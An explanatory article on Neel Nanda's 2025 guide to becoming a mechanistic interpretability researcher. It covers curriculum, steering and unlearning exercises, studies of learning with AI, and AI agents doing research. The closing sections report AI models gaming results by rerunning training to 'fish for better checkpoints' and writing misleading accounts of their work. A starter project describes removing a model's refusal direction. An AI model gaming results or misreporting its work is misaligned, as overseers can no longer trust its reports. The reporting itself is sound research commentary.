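# Neel Nanda's 2025 guide to becoming a mechanistic interpretability researcher

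## The 2025 guide and the 2022 guide it replaced

In September 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, a long practical guide for people who want to study what happens inside AI models and often have nobody to teach them. It runs from the first month of study, through small practice projects, to published papers and job applications. It updates his shorter guide from December 2022, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*. Since then he had changed his mind about what the field is for, along with a fair amount of his practical advice.

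### Basic terms

Researchers do not agree on one definition of mechanistic interpretability. In 2025, Nanda defined it as any way of understanding a model that uses its internals, meaning its weights (the numbers that training fixes) and its activations (the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes a text). The models are mostly transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector and adds to it, and much of the research consists of reading or altering it.

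A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect whether a concept is present. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of the model into another to see which ones cause a behaviour. Suppose a model is completing a sentence about the capital of Italy, and a researcher pastes in one layer's activations from a sentence about France. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, those activations probably carry the information about the country. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network, to rewrite activations as a combination of a few units, hoping that people can interpret each unit. Black-box methods study a model using only its inputs and outputs.

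Ambitious reverse engineering aims to explain all or nearly all of a model's computation in terms people understand. Pragmatic interpretability is more modest, and its supporters judge research by whether partial understanding helps with a concrete safety problem. Many of their goals lie in the future and can't be measured directly, so they use objective, measurable proxy tasks that stand in for those goals. Research taste is the set of intuitions that let a researcher pick good problems and predict which ideas will work.

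### Nanda and his MATS stream

Nanda writes in *About Me* that he studied mathematics at Cambridge, tried quantitative finance and then spent a year on AI safety internships. He then worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah, a founder of the field, and then independently before joining DeepMind. He also created TransformerLens, a software library for running experiments on the internals of language models. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, partly credits the field's early growth to a month of daily blog posts that Nanda wrote to overcome perfectionism.

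Most of his mentoring goes through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a nonprofit that matches people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors. MATS offers its winter 2027 cohort a twelve-week fellowship with a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. In August 2026 MATS said it had supported over 630 researchers, who had together produced more than 215 papers.

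Each mentor runs a "stream", and Nanda's has an unusually long selection process. In the round he advertised in August 2025, applicants chose a research problem, spent about 12 hours on it (20 at most) and sent him a write-up. About 32 would then enter a paid, five-week online exploration phase, with three weeks of part-time preparation followed by a two-week full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda would choose about eight people, largely based on the sprint, for twelve weeks in Berkeley, where each pair writes a paper and meets him for an hour and a half a week. The next round kept the five-week phase for about 32 people, from 2 February to 6 March 2026, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a mailing-list announcement.

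In that August 2025 call, Nanda wrote that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. Seven former scholars were doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and almost all recent scholars had been joint first author of at least one paper at a major machine learning conference. A later MATS profile, *Neel Nanda*, gives the number of scholars as about 60.

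This is good evidence that Nanda is an effective supervisor. It is weaker evidence that a reader working alone could get the same results from his written advice, because the people counted in the publication figures had passed two rounds of selection and then received his attention every week. They did not need prior experience to be selected, though. Five of the eight scholars in the cohort then under way had done little or no interpretability before, and recent cohorts included seven undergraduates and two quantitative traders. Nanda also helped eight to ten people who did not advance beyond an exploration phase write papers from their sprints.

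### The 2022 guide

The 2022 guide's central rule is that learners should spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with model internals. Nanda's reason is that a simple experiment on a small model takes minutes, while ordinary machine learning experiments take hours or days, so a learner can test a paper's basic claims while reading it. Nanda also saw no sharp line between studying and doing research.

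Nanda kept editing the page after December 2022, so some details are newer than that date. For example, it mentions LLaMA 7B, which Meta released in February 2023. The page begins with four steps, each with a test of success. When a reader asked in the comments how long the steps should take, Nanda replied with the rough figures in the last column.

| Step | Success criterion | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
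| Machine learning prerequisites | Write and train a small network in PyTorch, a programming library, to recognise handwritten digits | 10–40 hours |
| Transformers | Write GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, without copying and pasting, in a notebook that comes with tests | 10–20 hours |
| Tools | Work through a TransformerLens tutorial and understand 80% of the solutions | 10–20 hours |
| Key concepts (optional) | Read Nanda's glossary of the field and have a rough intuition for 80% of its sections | 5–20 hours |

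That adds up to between 35 and 100 hours. Nanda called himself bad at time estimates and kept the numbers out of the guide because people who took longer might feel bad. He also deliberately kept the entry requirements low. He and Jess Smith list linear algebra, basic probability and calculus, Python and PyTorch as prerequisites, and argue that most people wildly overestimate the skills they need to begin.

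After the four steps, the reader chooses among three paths. The default is to find an exciting paper, replicate most of it and extend it, for instance by checking whether its claims hold in other models. A bolder option is to take a problem from *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list Nanda wrote and graded by difficulty. He steers newcomers to the two easiest grades because their sense of what should be easy will be badly off. He suggests picking five favourites, spending a day or two on each, and keeping the best. The third path is to read around the field, with code open alongside. He advises anyone who feels stuck after several weeks on one path to try another for a few days.

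### What changed by 2025

The 2025 guide replaces the 2022 guide's choice of paths with three stages. The reader first learns the basics in at most a month, then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, the reader works in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping most projects and developing the good ones into full papers.

The month in the 2025 guide is a limit, whereas the 2022 figures were guesses at how long the work would take. Nanda counts the month as about 200 working hours, twice the top of his old estimate, so he is not asking learners to hurry more than before, though they have more techniques and reading to cover. Learners now move on when the month ends rather than after passing a test, and Nanda warns that they will not feel finished. This seems aimed at people who spend months reading papers before writing any code, which he describes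 as a common mistake among academic types. Accordingly, the guide no longer treats reading around the field as a separate path. In 2022 Nanda preferred understanding a few papers deeply to skimming many, but he now recommends skimming widely and reading at least one paper properly.

The 2022 guide advised starting with small models, from a one-layer transformer up to two billion parameters (a parameter is a single weight). Nanda considered six or seven billion the reasonable upper limit, and he found anything that did not fit on one graphics processor a massive pain to work with. The 2025 guide still suggests GPT-2 for practice in coding the techniques, but it recommends recent open models for research. Part of the old restriction came from the tools, which have since improved. Nanda recommends TransformerLens for models of up to nine billion parameters and another library, nnsight, for larger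 ones. Beginners can also use nnsight to run some experiments on a hosted model with 405 billion parameters.

In the 2022 guide, Nanda discusses language models almost entirely as things to study. He suggests using them as tools only once, when he remarks that ChatGPT or Copilot can help with a plotting library. In the 2025 guide, he wants learners to use them all the time to explain papers, set exercises, criticise the learners' own explanations and write research code. He expected this part of the guide to go out of date fast, and the models he recommends have since had successors.

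In the 2025 guide, Nanda no longer uses the 200 open problems as the source of projects. Beginners now choose from a short list of recent papers to replicate and extend, or explore strange models, and Nanda tells them not to worry about novelty. Later they have to come up with their own ideas.

The definition of the field matters more than any of this. In his *mechanistic interpretability quickstart guide*, which condenses the 2022 guide for a weekend hackathon, Nanda defined the field as the study of reverse-engineering neural networks and used Olah's comparison to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file. A linear probe that flags deception is at best a side product under that definition, because it recovers no algorithm, but it counts in full under the 2025 definition if it helps someone understand the model. Oddly, steering a model just to change its behaviour falls outside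 the 2025 definition, because the purpose is control, yet Nanda still teaches steering vectors as a useful technique.

A reader of the 2025 guide asked whether "mechanistic" required causal evidence, such as showing that changing the activations predictably changes the behaviour. Nanda answered that the meaning had drifted somewhat. He now treats the use of internals and the rigour of the evidence as separate questions, and he cares about both. In *About Me*, he still uses the older language, describing his team's job as trying to reverse engineer what a network has learned.

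Much of the 2025 guide's extra length covers topics that the 2022 guide barely mentioned. In 2022, Nanda discussed writing mainly as a way to digest other people's papers, by blogging about them or explaining them to a friend. He mentioned mentorship only in passing, noting that original research is very hard as a first project without it, and he didn't discuss careers. The new guide has full sections on writing up results, finding a mentor, what employers look for and whether to do a PhD. Nanda presumably added these because he had supervised dozens of people by then.

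### What stayed the same

In both guides, Nanda urges readers to start experiments before they feel ready. In 2022 he described building elaborate infrastructure and polishing a project proposal as ways of stalling, and said that research should feel closer to a weekend hackathon than to a two-month internship. In 2025 he adds numbers, advising readers to make a new plot every few minutes when experiments are quick and to change approach after two hours without learning anything.

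In both guides, Nanda also advises researchers to try to refute their own hypotheses. The most common error he saw among junior researchers in 2022 was giving an elaborate explanation for a behaviour that had a simple one. He advised them to look for evidence against their favoured explanation, starting by making many small edits to the prompt to see which ones broke the behaviour. This is a black-box method, so his later enthusiasm for such methods was not a complete reversal. In the 2025 guide, he says more bluntly that every research result is false until proven otherwise, and that more exciting results deserve more suspicion.

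Nanda makes a similar apology in both guides. He opens the 2022 guide by admitting that it mostly links to resources he made himself, because there were few others. He calls the 2025 guide deliberately highly opinionated, and explains that many of its links go to his own work because he knows it best. He also labels his views on the state of the field as separate from the practical advice, so that readers can take them or leave them, but his choice of starter papers and techniques reflects those views too.

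### Revisions since publication

The guide is dated 2 September 2025. On 1 December 2025 Nanda added a note to its summary, pointing to new posts on a "much more pragmatic approach" to research and on directions his team found promising. In one of them, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Lewis Smith and six co-authors announce that the DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. Nanda presented the posts the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and tied the new approach to proxy tasks on present-day models. The September guide already contained the core of this position, so the note extends the advice without contradicting it.

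Nanda does not appear to have replaced the guide in 2026 or revised its substance. The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum is still dated September 2025 and includes an invitation to apply to his stream by 23 December of that year. His outlook also seems stable. In its profile of him for the winter 2027 streams, MATS dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024, more than a year before the guide, and describes him as willing to use model internals or simple black-box methods, whichever suits the problem.

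## Learning the basics and running first small projects

The first stage in Nanda's guide is a month of basics for someone who already knows some Python and machine learning. The aim is to learn only enough to pick up everything else by doing research.

### The first month

Learners should start with linear algebra, which Nanda rates far above any other mathematics for this work. For example, a linear probe takes a dot product with the residual stream, which is a vector, and steering adds another vector to it. Learners should know what a change of basis does, how a low-rank matrix differs from a full-rank one, and why singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into rotations and stretches, works. They also need some basic probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus. He suggests skipping other mathematics unless they enjoy it.

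Next, the learner writes a small transformer like GPT-2 from scratch. Nanda recommends ARENA, a set of coding tutorials by Callum McDougall. The exercise teaches PyTorch and should also make later experiments easier to understand, because someone who has written the code that adds a layer's output to the residual stream knows where to intervene.

Nanda lists four essential interpretability techniques: activation patching, linear probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and maximally activating examples. For SAEs, learners only need to be able to use one that someone else has trained. To find maximally activating examples, a researcher runs a model over a lot of text and collects the passages that most strongly activate one neuron or SAE unit. If the top twenty are all about baseball, the unit may represent baseball, although it could also respond more weakly to other things. Learners should be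 able to code each technique on GPT-2 Small. They can look things up and get help from a language model, as long as they can explain the core of the technique to a friend.

Learners need only one software library at this point, either TransformerLens or nnsight. Nanda also wants them to try black-box methods, and he thinks the right first step is often just to talk to the model. One project he supervised, on apparent self-preservation in frontier models, started with simple black-box techniques, and they turned out to be enough.

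For most papers, learners need only skim the summary and abstract. When they read one in full, Nanda wants them to write their own summary and work out what problem the paper addresses.

All this has to fit into the month's 200 or so working hours. Part-timers can spread those hours over a longer period, and people with a head start should move on sooner. Nanda argues for stopping there because learners find out which gaps in their knowledge matter by doing a project, and he is happy for them to pause a project for half a day to study something they are missing. He offers no evidence that 200 hours is better than 100 or 400, but moving on too early seems easier to fix than moving on too late, since a few half-days of study can fill the gaps.

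### The steering exercise

Nanda classes steering vectors as nice to have, but he gives one exercise on them that uses much of the month's material. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through a model such as GPT-2 Small, and records the residual stream at a middle layer. Then they average each group and subtract:

v = mean(happy) − mean(sad)

While GPT-2 generates replies to some new prompts, the learner adds a multiple of v to its residual stream h:

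h′ = h + αv

Another language model rates how happy the replies seem, and the ratings should go up.

As an invented example, suppose activations have two dimensions instead of GPT-2 Small's 768. The happy activations average (5, 2) and the sad ones average (2, 4), so v = (3, −2). For a neutral prompt with h = (3, 4), setting α to 1 gives h′ = (6, 2), which is close to the happy average. Setting α to 0.1 gives (3.3, 3.8), and the replies will probably not change. Setting α to 10 gives (33, −16), which is more than seven times as long as the original vector. The later layers never received similar vectors in training, so the model will probably produce gibberish. Nanda therefore tells learners to try many values of α.

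He also tells them to leave out the first token of each prompt, because its activations are often huge and unlike those of the other tokens. In the same invented example, suppose the first token always has the activation (100, 0), and the happy prompts have four more tokens while the sad prompts have nine. Averaging over every token gives (24, 1.6) for happy and (11.8, 3.6) for sad, so v becomes (12.2, −2). Most of that vector comes from the happy prompts being shorter.

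If the ratings stay flat at every value of α, the layer may be wrong or the values may be too small. The ratings can also rise when the text is bad, which is easier to miss. For example, the model might repeat "happy" forty times and get full marks from the rater, so the learner has to read the replies. The learner should also try adding a random vector of the same length. If that raises the ratings just as much, v has nothing to do with happiness.

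### Why choosing ideas comes last

After the first month, Nanda recommends starting with the research skills that give the fastest feedback, rather than trying to learn every skill at once, as learners tend to do. Someone who writes and debugs an experiment, or interprets a single result, usually finds out within minutes or hours whether they did it well. Each attempt at exploring a problem without getting stuck, or at writing up a result, takes days. Finding out whether dropping a project was the right decision takes weeks, and finding out whether an idea was any good takes months.

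Nanda advises beginners to practise running experiments before coming up with research ideas, mostly because they learn faster from more attempts. A beginner might debug ten experiments in a day but will see only a few research ideas through in a year. Until they have some research taste, he tells them to "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor. He warns that beginners often become convinced of their own ideas well before they can recognise the bad ones.

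The ordering of skills is rough, as Nanda acknowledges by listing slow skills inside the fast ones. A learner running an experiment finds out quickly if the code crashes, but may get no feedback if the code runs and splits the text into tokens slightly wrongly.

### Throwaway projects

In the short projects of the second stage, learners practise two parts of research, which Nanda calls exploration and understanding.

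Researchers explore when they have no clear hypothesis, and Nanda says this often takes up more than half of a project. They don't need a plan and aim to learn as much as possible per hour. Besides changing approach after two fruitless hours, they can pick another problem after two or three dead ends. Before any experiment that takes more than half an hour, they should look for a faster way to get the same information. Nanda also warns against switching so often that one never learns to get unstuck, though beginners will have to judge for themselves how often is too often.

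The stage Nanda calls "understanding" starts once the researcher has a specific claim to test. The researcher sets a five-minute timer, lists ways the claim could be false, and then designs experiments to check them.

One of his suggested starter projects extends a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi, Nanda and colleagues that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. Applying their method to a new model is easy because the learner can reuse the original prompts. Extending it to a concept other than refusal is harder because it requires new data.

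A learner might begin by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones, as in the steering exercise, and scaling the result to length one. Call this direction r. The first plot could show, layer by layer, how far each prompt's activations point along r. If the two groups separate clearly from the middle layers onwards, those layers are a good place to intervene. The learner then removes the direction while the model answers:

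h′ = h − (h · r)r

Suppose that refusals on 50 new harmful requests fall from 48 to 5 (again, invented numbers). This is the point at which a beginner is most likely to stop and celebrate. There are several ways the result could mislead:

- The direction might track violent vocabulary instead of refusal. The learner can test harmless questions such as how to kill a frozen computer program. If the model answers them readily while its activations point strongly along r, the claim is in trouble.
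- Removing r might damage the model in general, so the learner should check that it still answers ordinary questions well, and that removing a random direction does not have the same effect.
- The script might count apologies. A model that stops apologising but gives useless answers would look cured.
- The chat format might be wrong for this model. Nanda warns that this can degrade a model only slightly while corrupting the results.

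Adding r to harmless requests is a good further test, because the model should start refusing them.

Whatever the result, the project ends with a post-mortem of at least an hour, in which the learner goes over what they tried, what worked, which mistakes they made and what they would change next time. These projects exist to teach, so the hour is justified even when the project lasted only a day. Someone who realises that they didn't read the model's answers until the third day, for example, can read them earlier the next week.

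### Language models as tutors and coding aids

Nanda thinks language models often outperform novices, though they struggle to outperform experts, so a newcomer without a teacher can gain a lot from them. He recommends giving a model the relevant paper or source code, explaining the idea back to it in one's own words, and asking for corrections and exercises.

Language models are bad at criticising their users' work. Nanda gets around this by pretending that someone else did the work, so that agreeing with the user means being critical. One such prompt is "A friend wrote this explanation and asked for brutally honest feedback." A model prompted this way may also invent faults, so learners still have to check each criticism. For research hypotheses, Nanda says the trick probably won't work but might help.

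To catch made-up facts, Nanda puts the same question to several models, then gives one model's answer to another and asks for the answer's strengths and weaknesses. If a point appears in both original answers, he considers it probably real. That is reasonable for random errors, but models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. For questions about a paper, it is safer to ask for supporting quotations and look them up. Nanda also suggests this, though he admits he often doesn't bother.

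Nanda says learners doing tutorials should use a model only in the browser, as a tutor, and never paste in its code. For research code, he thinks AI should be a core part of the work. He prefers Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, because it makes the AI's code easier to read. He finds Claude Code, an agent that does more of the work by itself, tempting but bad for learning, and would keep it for first drafts and throwaway work. Even in research, he wants people to try a new library by hand first. If AI wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he recommends rewriting it by hand before publishing.

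To support using AI this heavily, Nanda cites the striking improvement in his MATS scholars from one cohort to the next, and he credits better models with a good part of it. The cohorts may also have differed in other ways.

### Trials of learning with AI help

Nobody appears to have tested Nanda's curriculum, but several teams have run controlled studies of people learning to program with AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the trial closest to his readers' situation. Its 52 participants used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two Trio tasks, and a random half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work, reports average scores of 50% for the group that had the assistant and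 67% for the group that didn't. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
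| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

This fits Nanda's advice to use models as tutors, but the best score comes from only two people, and because participants chose their own approach, the more motivated ones may simply have asked more questions. The table also doesn't particularly support the ban on pasting, because the two top scorers had the assistant write their code and then made sure they understood it.

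*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) reports a similar pattern among beginners. It compared 55 computer science students who wrote short C programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the programs (89% against 69%) but lower on a quiz about the tasks and their own code (41% against 53%). Two days later the quiz scores were 39% and 52%. The ChatGPT users may have remembered less partly because they spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes against 24. *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities* (Chen and Jiang, 2025), an experiment with 24 undergraduates, likewise found that having ChatGPT generate complete solutions improved students' work without consistently improving their knowledge.

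*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to Nanda's preference for Cursor over more independent agents. In it, 54 students built a small web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. Students with the agent completed more of the game but understood their own code much less, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Those who approved the agent's edits file by file answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted edits automatically. However, the students who approved edits file by file already knew more about web programming, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. Reading the AI's code therefore probably helps, as Nanda assumes, but it seems to be a poor substitute for writing the code oneself.

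These were single sessions, and results across whole courses are less discouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants, and found no significant effect on exam results. Students did much better when they could use AI in the exam (0.76 standard deviations), but when they could not, the estimate was −0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.24, so AI help had no clear average effect on what they could do alone.

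Results outside programming are more encouraging. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it. A week later the gain was 0.21, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The gain held up among students who mainly asked for explanations and disappeared among the few who had AI write the essay, though again the students had chosen how to use it. Some of the initial gain may come from cheating, since more of the AI group admitted to breaking the test rules, and excluding everyone who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, and the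 AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains.

Both groups in Contractor and Reyes's experiment spent the same time learning, whereas Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT users finished early. Nanda's first month has a fixed length, like the learning time in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, so a learner who saves an hour with AI and spends it on another exercise may do better than the programming trials suggest.

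It is less clear that learners need a restricted tutor. The Technical University of Munich's page *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* favours tutors that give hints over unrestricted AI. But in the trial behind it, every group learned the same amount, and Contractor and Reyes note that students gained about as much knowledge from ChatGPT as from the restricted tutor.

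The evidence supports Nanda's rule for tutorials, at least as a warning against letting AI do the exercises. It supports his advice for the second stage less well. He wants beginners to practise writing and debugging experiments first, and Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in debugging. He might reply that researchers will always have AI for debugging, and that they learn more by running three times as many experiments. He may be right, but none of these studies lasted long enough or measured the right skills to settle it. A cautious beginner could write the first version of each new kind of experiment by hand and use AI for repeats and plotting.

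### Advice that has dated

Nanda named Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 Thinking as good models to learn with. All three now have successors, but his advice to pay for a strong reasoning model still makes sense. The trials are limited evidence about learning with such models, because Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, which Nanda had told readers to avoid. Better models might explain things more clearly, or they might leave learners with fewer errors to fix and so less practice.

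Nanda's choice of Cursor over Claude Code also needs rechecking, since it is based on how the two tools worked in September 2025. Bergh and Vassar built their statistical analysis with Claude Code and a 2026 model, Fable 5.1, then tested the code and checked the results in separate statistics software. These checks are a less laborious version of Nanda's rule about rewriting key experiments by hand.

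The open models he suggested studying, with Qwen3 as the default, date from the same month, and he warned that the best choice changes a lot. Using an older model matters little for a throwaway project, and he recommended GPT-2 for practice when it was already six years old.

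## From short sprints to published work, mentors and jobs

After a few weeks of throwaway projects, learners start to choose projects more carefully and write up the good ones. Nanda expects the change to be gradual and warns that projects will still often fail.

### Sprints and pivots

After each sprint of one or two weeks, learners spend an hour or two on a post-mortem and then decide whether to continue. Nanda's default is to switch projects unless the current one seems truly promising. Learners who follow this rule will still end up with a longer project eventually, when a sprint goes well enough to continue.

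During a sprint, Nanda recommends stopping every hour or two to check for progress. After five hours without learning anything new, the learner should probably try another approach, and after two days they should seriously consider another project. The five-hour limit is longer than the two hours he allows in throwaway projects. He doesn't say where the numbers come from, and they are best read as rules of thumb.

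Both limits measure time without learning rather than time without success. Someone who rules out four explanations in two days has learned a lot, even if they have nothing to publish.

The main risk is dropping a good idea because of a bad test. Suppose a steering vector raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 60%. If the researcher tests it on 20 questions, the model will get ten or fewer right about a quarter of the time, and the vector will seem useless. With 200 questions, the chance of seeing no improvement is roughly one in 400.

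An AI agent made this mistake in a recent experiment, abandoning its best ideas too early and then sticking with weak ones for too long. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of API credit for each. Both times the agent started with its most ambitious idea and gave it up within ten hours, after tests on small datasets that it had picked by hand or made up. It never fundamentally changed its approach after that, even though it kept recommending rejection when it reviewed its own drafts.

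*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a clearer case of quitting too early, because the abandoned idea was good. The research group Epoch AI had asked models to invent a training method as good as SDPO, which human researchers had recently published. Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, tried to implement the method but gave up after several experiments gave negative results.

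Nanda more often sees people stay with a project too long than drop it too early, and he says pressing his MATS scholars to pivot is among the most valuable things he does for them. Learners lose less than professionals do by dropping a good project, because they also learn from the next one, so his default of moving on probably suits them. But in the post-mortem, they should also ask whether, if the idea were right, the test would have shown it.

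### Standards of evidence

In his April 2025 post *My Research Process*, Nanda names truth-seeking, prioritisation and moving fast as the most important research mindsets. The guide keeps all three and adds knowledge of the literature, but he renames moving fast "productivity" because he thinks the old name confused people. The guide gives its most detailed advice on truth-seeking. Nanda would rather read a careful negative result than a poorly supported positive one.

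A new method has to beat the alternatives people would otherwise use. For example, someone who makes a model more polite with a steering vector should compare it with asking for politeness in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They should also put as much effort into tuning the prompt as the vector. If they try fifty settings for the vector and only one prompt, the vector may win only because it had more chances. Models in Epoch AI's experiment exploited chance in a similar way by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

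Nanda also wants researchers to track which results they obtained before settling on a claim and which came afterwards, because a prediction that survives a planned test is better evidence than a pattern noticed in the results. Papers should include randomly chosen examples, so that readers see more than the best ones. Researchers should also read their own data, which Nanda says is often quite bad. Sometimes finding its flaws and building a better dataset is most of the project.

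One boring explanation to rule out is that an early layer of the model matters for every input, so its importance for a particular prompt isn't specific to that prompt.

### The unlearning example

Researchers should also run ablations on a complicated method, removing each part in turn to see whether the method still works. Nanda's example comes from unlearning, training a model to lose dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest.

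Li and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge along with an unlearning method that they first called CUT. CUT records a model's activations on the prompt "You are a novice at" some topic and subtracts its activations on "You are an expert at" the same topic. It then trains the model to move its activations h on hazardous text towards

h + c(novice − expert)

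where c sets the size of the push. On ordinary text, training keeps the activations close to their old values. In a model called Zephyr-7B, CUT cut accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%. Guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

Li and colleagues wrote that this vector was more precise than a generic direction. However, their main results compare CUT with three other unlearning methods, which can't show whether the direction mattered. An ablation could test this by swapping in a random vector of the same length. The later version of their method, RMU, trains the activations on hazardous text towards c·u, where u is a random direction that stays fixed during training.

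According to Nanda, follow-up work found that the original method was "just" adding a vector large enough to break the model, and that a random vector performed equally well. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai examined an RMU model in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024). On hazardous prompts, its activations suddenly grew at the layer that RMU targets, and the model wrote gibberish. When they removed the "junk" direction, using the same operation as in the refusal project, the model wrote coherently again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on biology and 45% of that lost on cybersecurity. Since the rest did not come back, RMU does more than add junk to the activations, and Nanda's "just" is too strong.

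Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning add new information to the model, which can hide how well the unlearning worked. This is probably less of a problem for Arditi and Chughtai's test, because removing one direction doesn't add biology knowledge to the model.

Arditi and Chughtai did not compare the two kinds of vector, so they can't confirm that a random one works equally well. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) provides some indirect support. It used a related method on Zephyr-7B, and a random vector reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 54.4% to 26.5%, about as low as CUT had. The methods differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison. The vector also had to stay the same throughout training. Drawing a new one at every step made the method fail, probably because successive updates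 undid each other.

### Why exciting results deserve more suspicion

Nanda argues that an exciting result is more likely to be false than an unexciting one, because most true results are unexciting and a fair number of false ones are exciting. This is partly because a bug in the code can produce an effect of any size, while real effects are usually modest.

Suppose that half of a group's 100 results are true, and that 10% of the true results and 40% of the false ones are exciting. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an exciting result is true is

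(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.2

Now suppose the group runs further checks, and that 90% of true results and 10% of false ones pass each check. The last two columns show the share of surviving results that are true.

| Kind of result | True | False | Share true | After passing one check | After passing two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exciting | 5 | 20 | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| Unexciting | 45 | 30 | 60% | 93% | 99% |

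With these invented numbers, an exciting result must pass two checks to be about as believable as an unexciting result that has passed one. The checks also have to be independent, because rerunning a faulty script reproduces the same error.

### Developing research taste

Nanda breaks research taste down into quick intuition, deep knowledge of the subject, and a sense of which problems matter and what people have already tried. Since one's own projects give feedback on taste so slowly, he suggests several quicker exercises, crediting Chris Olah for the inspiration:

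- Before meeting a mentor, write down some questions and predict the answers. Afterwards, ask the mentor to explain any that were surprising.
- Spend at least an hour listing 20 or more research ideas, and rate each out of ten before looking at the mentor's ratings. Discuss the biggest disagreements.
- Read a paper's introduction, then stop and predict its methods and main results.

The first two teach learners to imitate their mentor, which only helps if the mentor has good taste, and Nanda concedes that many don't. The third uses published papers, which mostly report ideas that worked, so a learner could do well by always predicting success and still be unable to recognise a bad idea.

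Learners can avoid both problems by making predictions about their work. Nanda recommends writing down why an experiment seems like the right choice and checking later whether it was. For the most promising ideas, he also suggests asking how surprising it would be if a month of work turned up nothing interesting. Learners who write down a probability can compare it with what happens, and after a dozen sprints they will have some idea how far to trust their enthusiasm.

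### Does the order of skills still make sense?

AI agents have become very good at writing and debugging experiments, the skills that Nanda wants beginners to practise first. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed broken GPU machines. The only human help with the engineering was a patch to the agent software.

The research was much worse. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One reviewer complained that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

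Epoch AI's test had a similar outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement. Both models wrote misleading accounts of their results, so people had to check everything.

Both studies are small. One covers two research questions, and its graders knew that AI had written the papers. The other covers a single training method. Agents are also improving quickly, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. But the gap hasn't closed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects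 of its employees.

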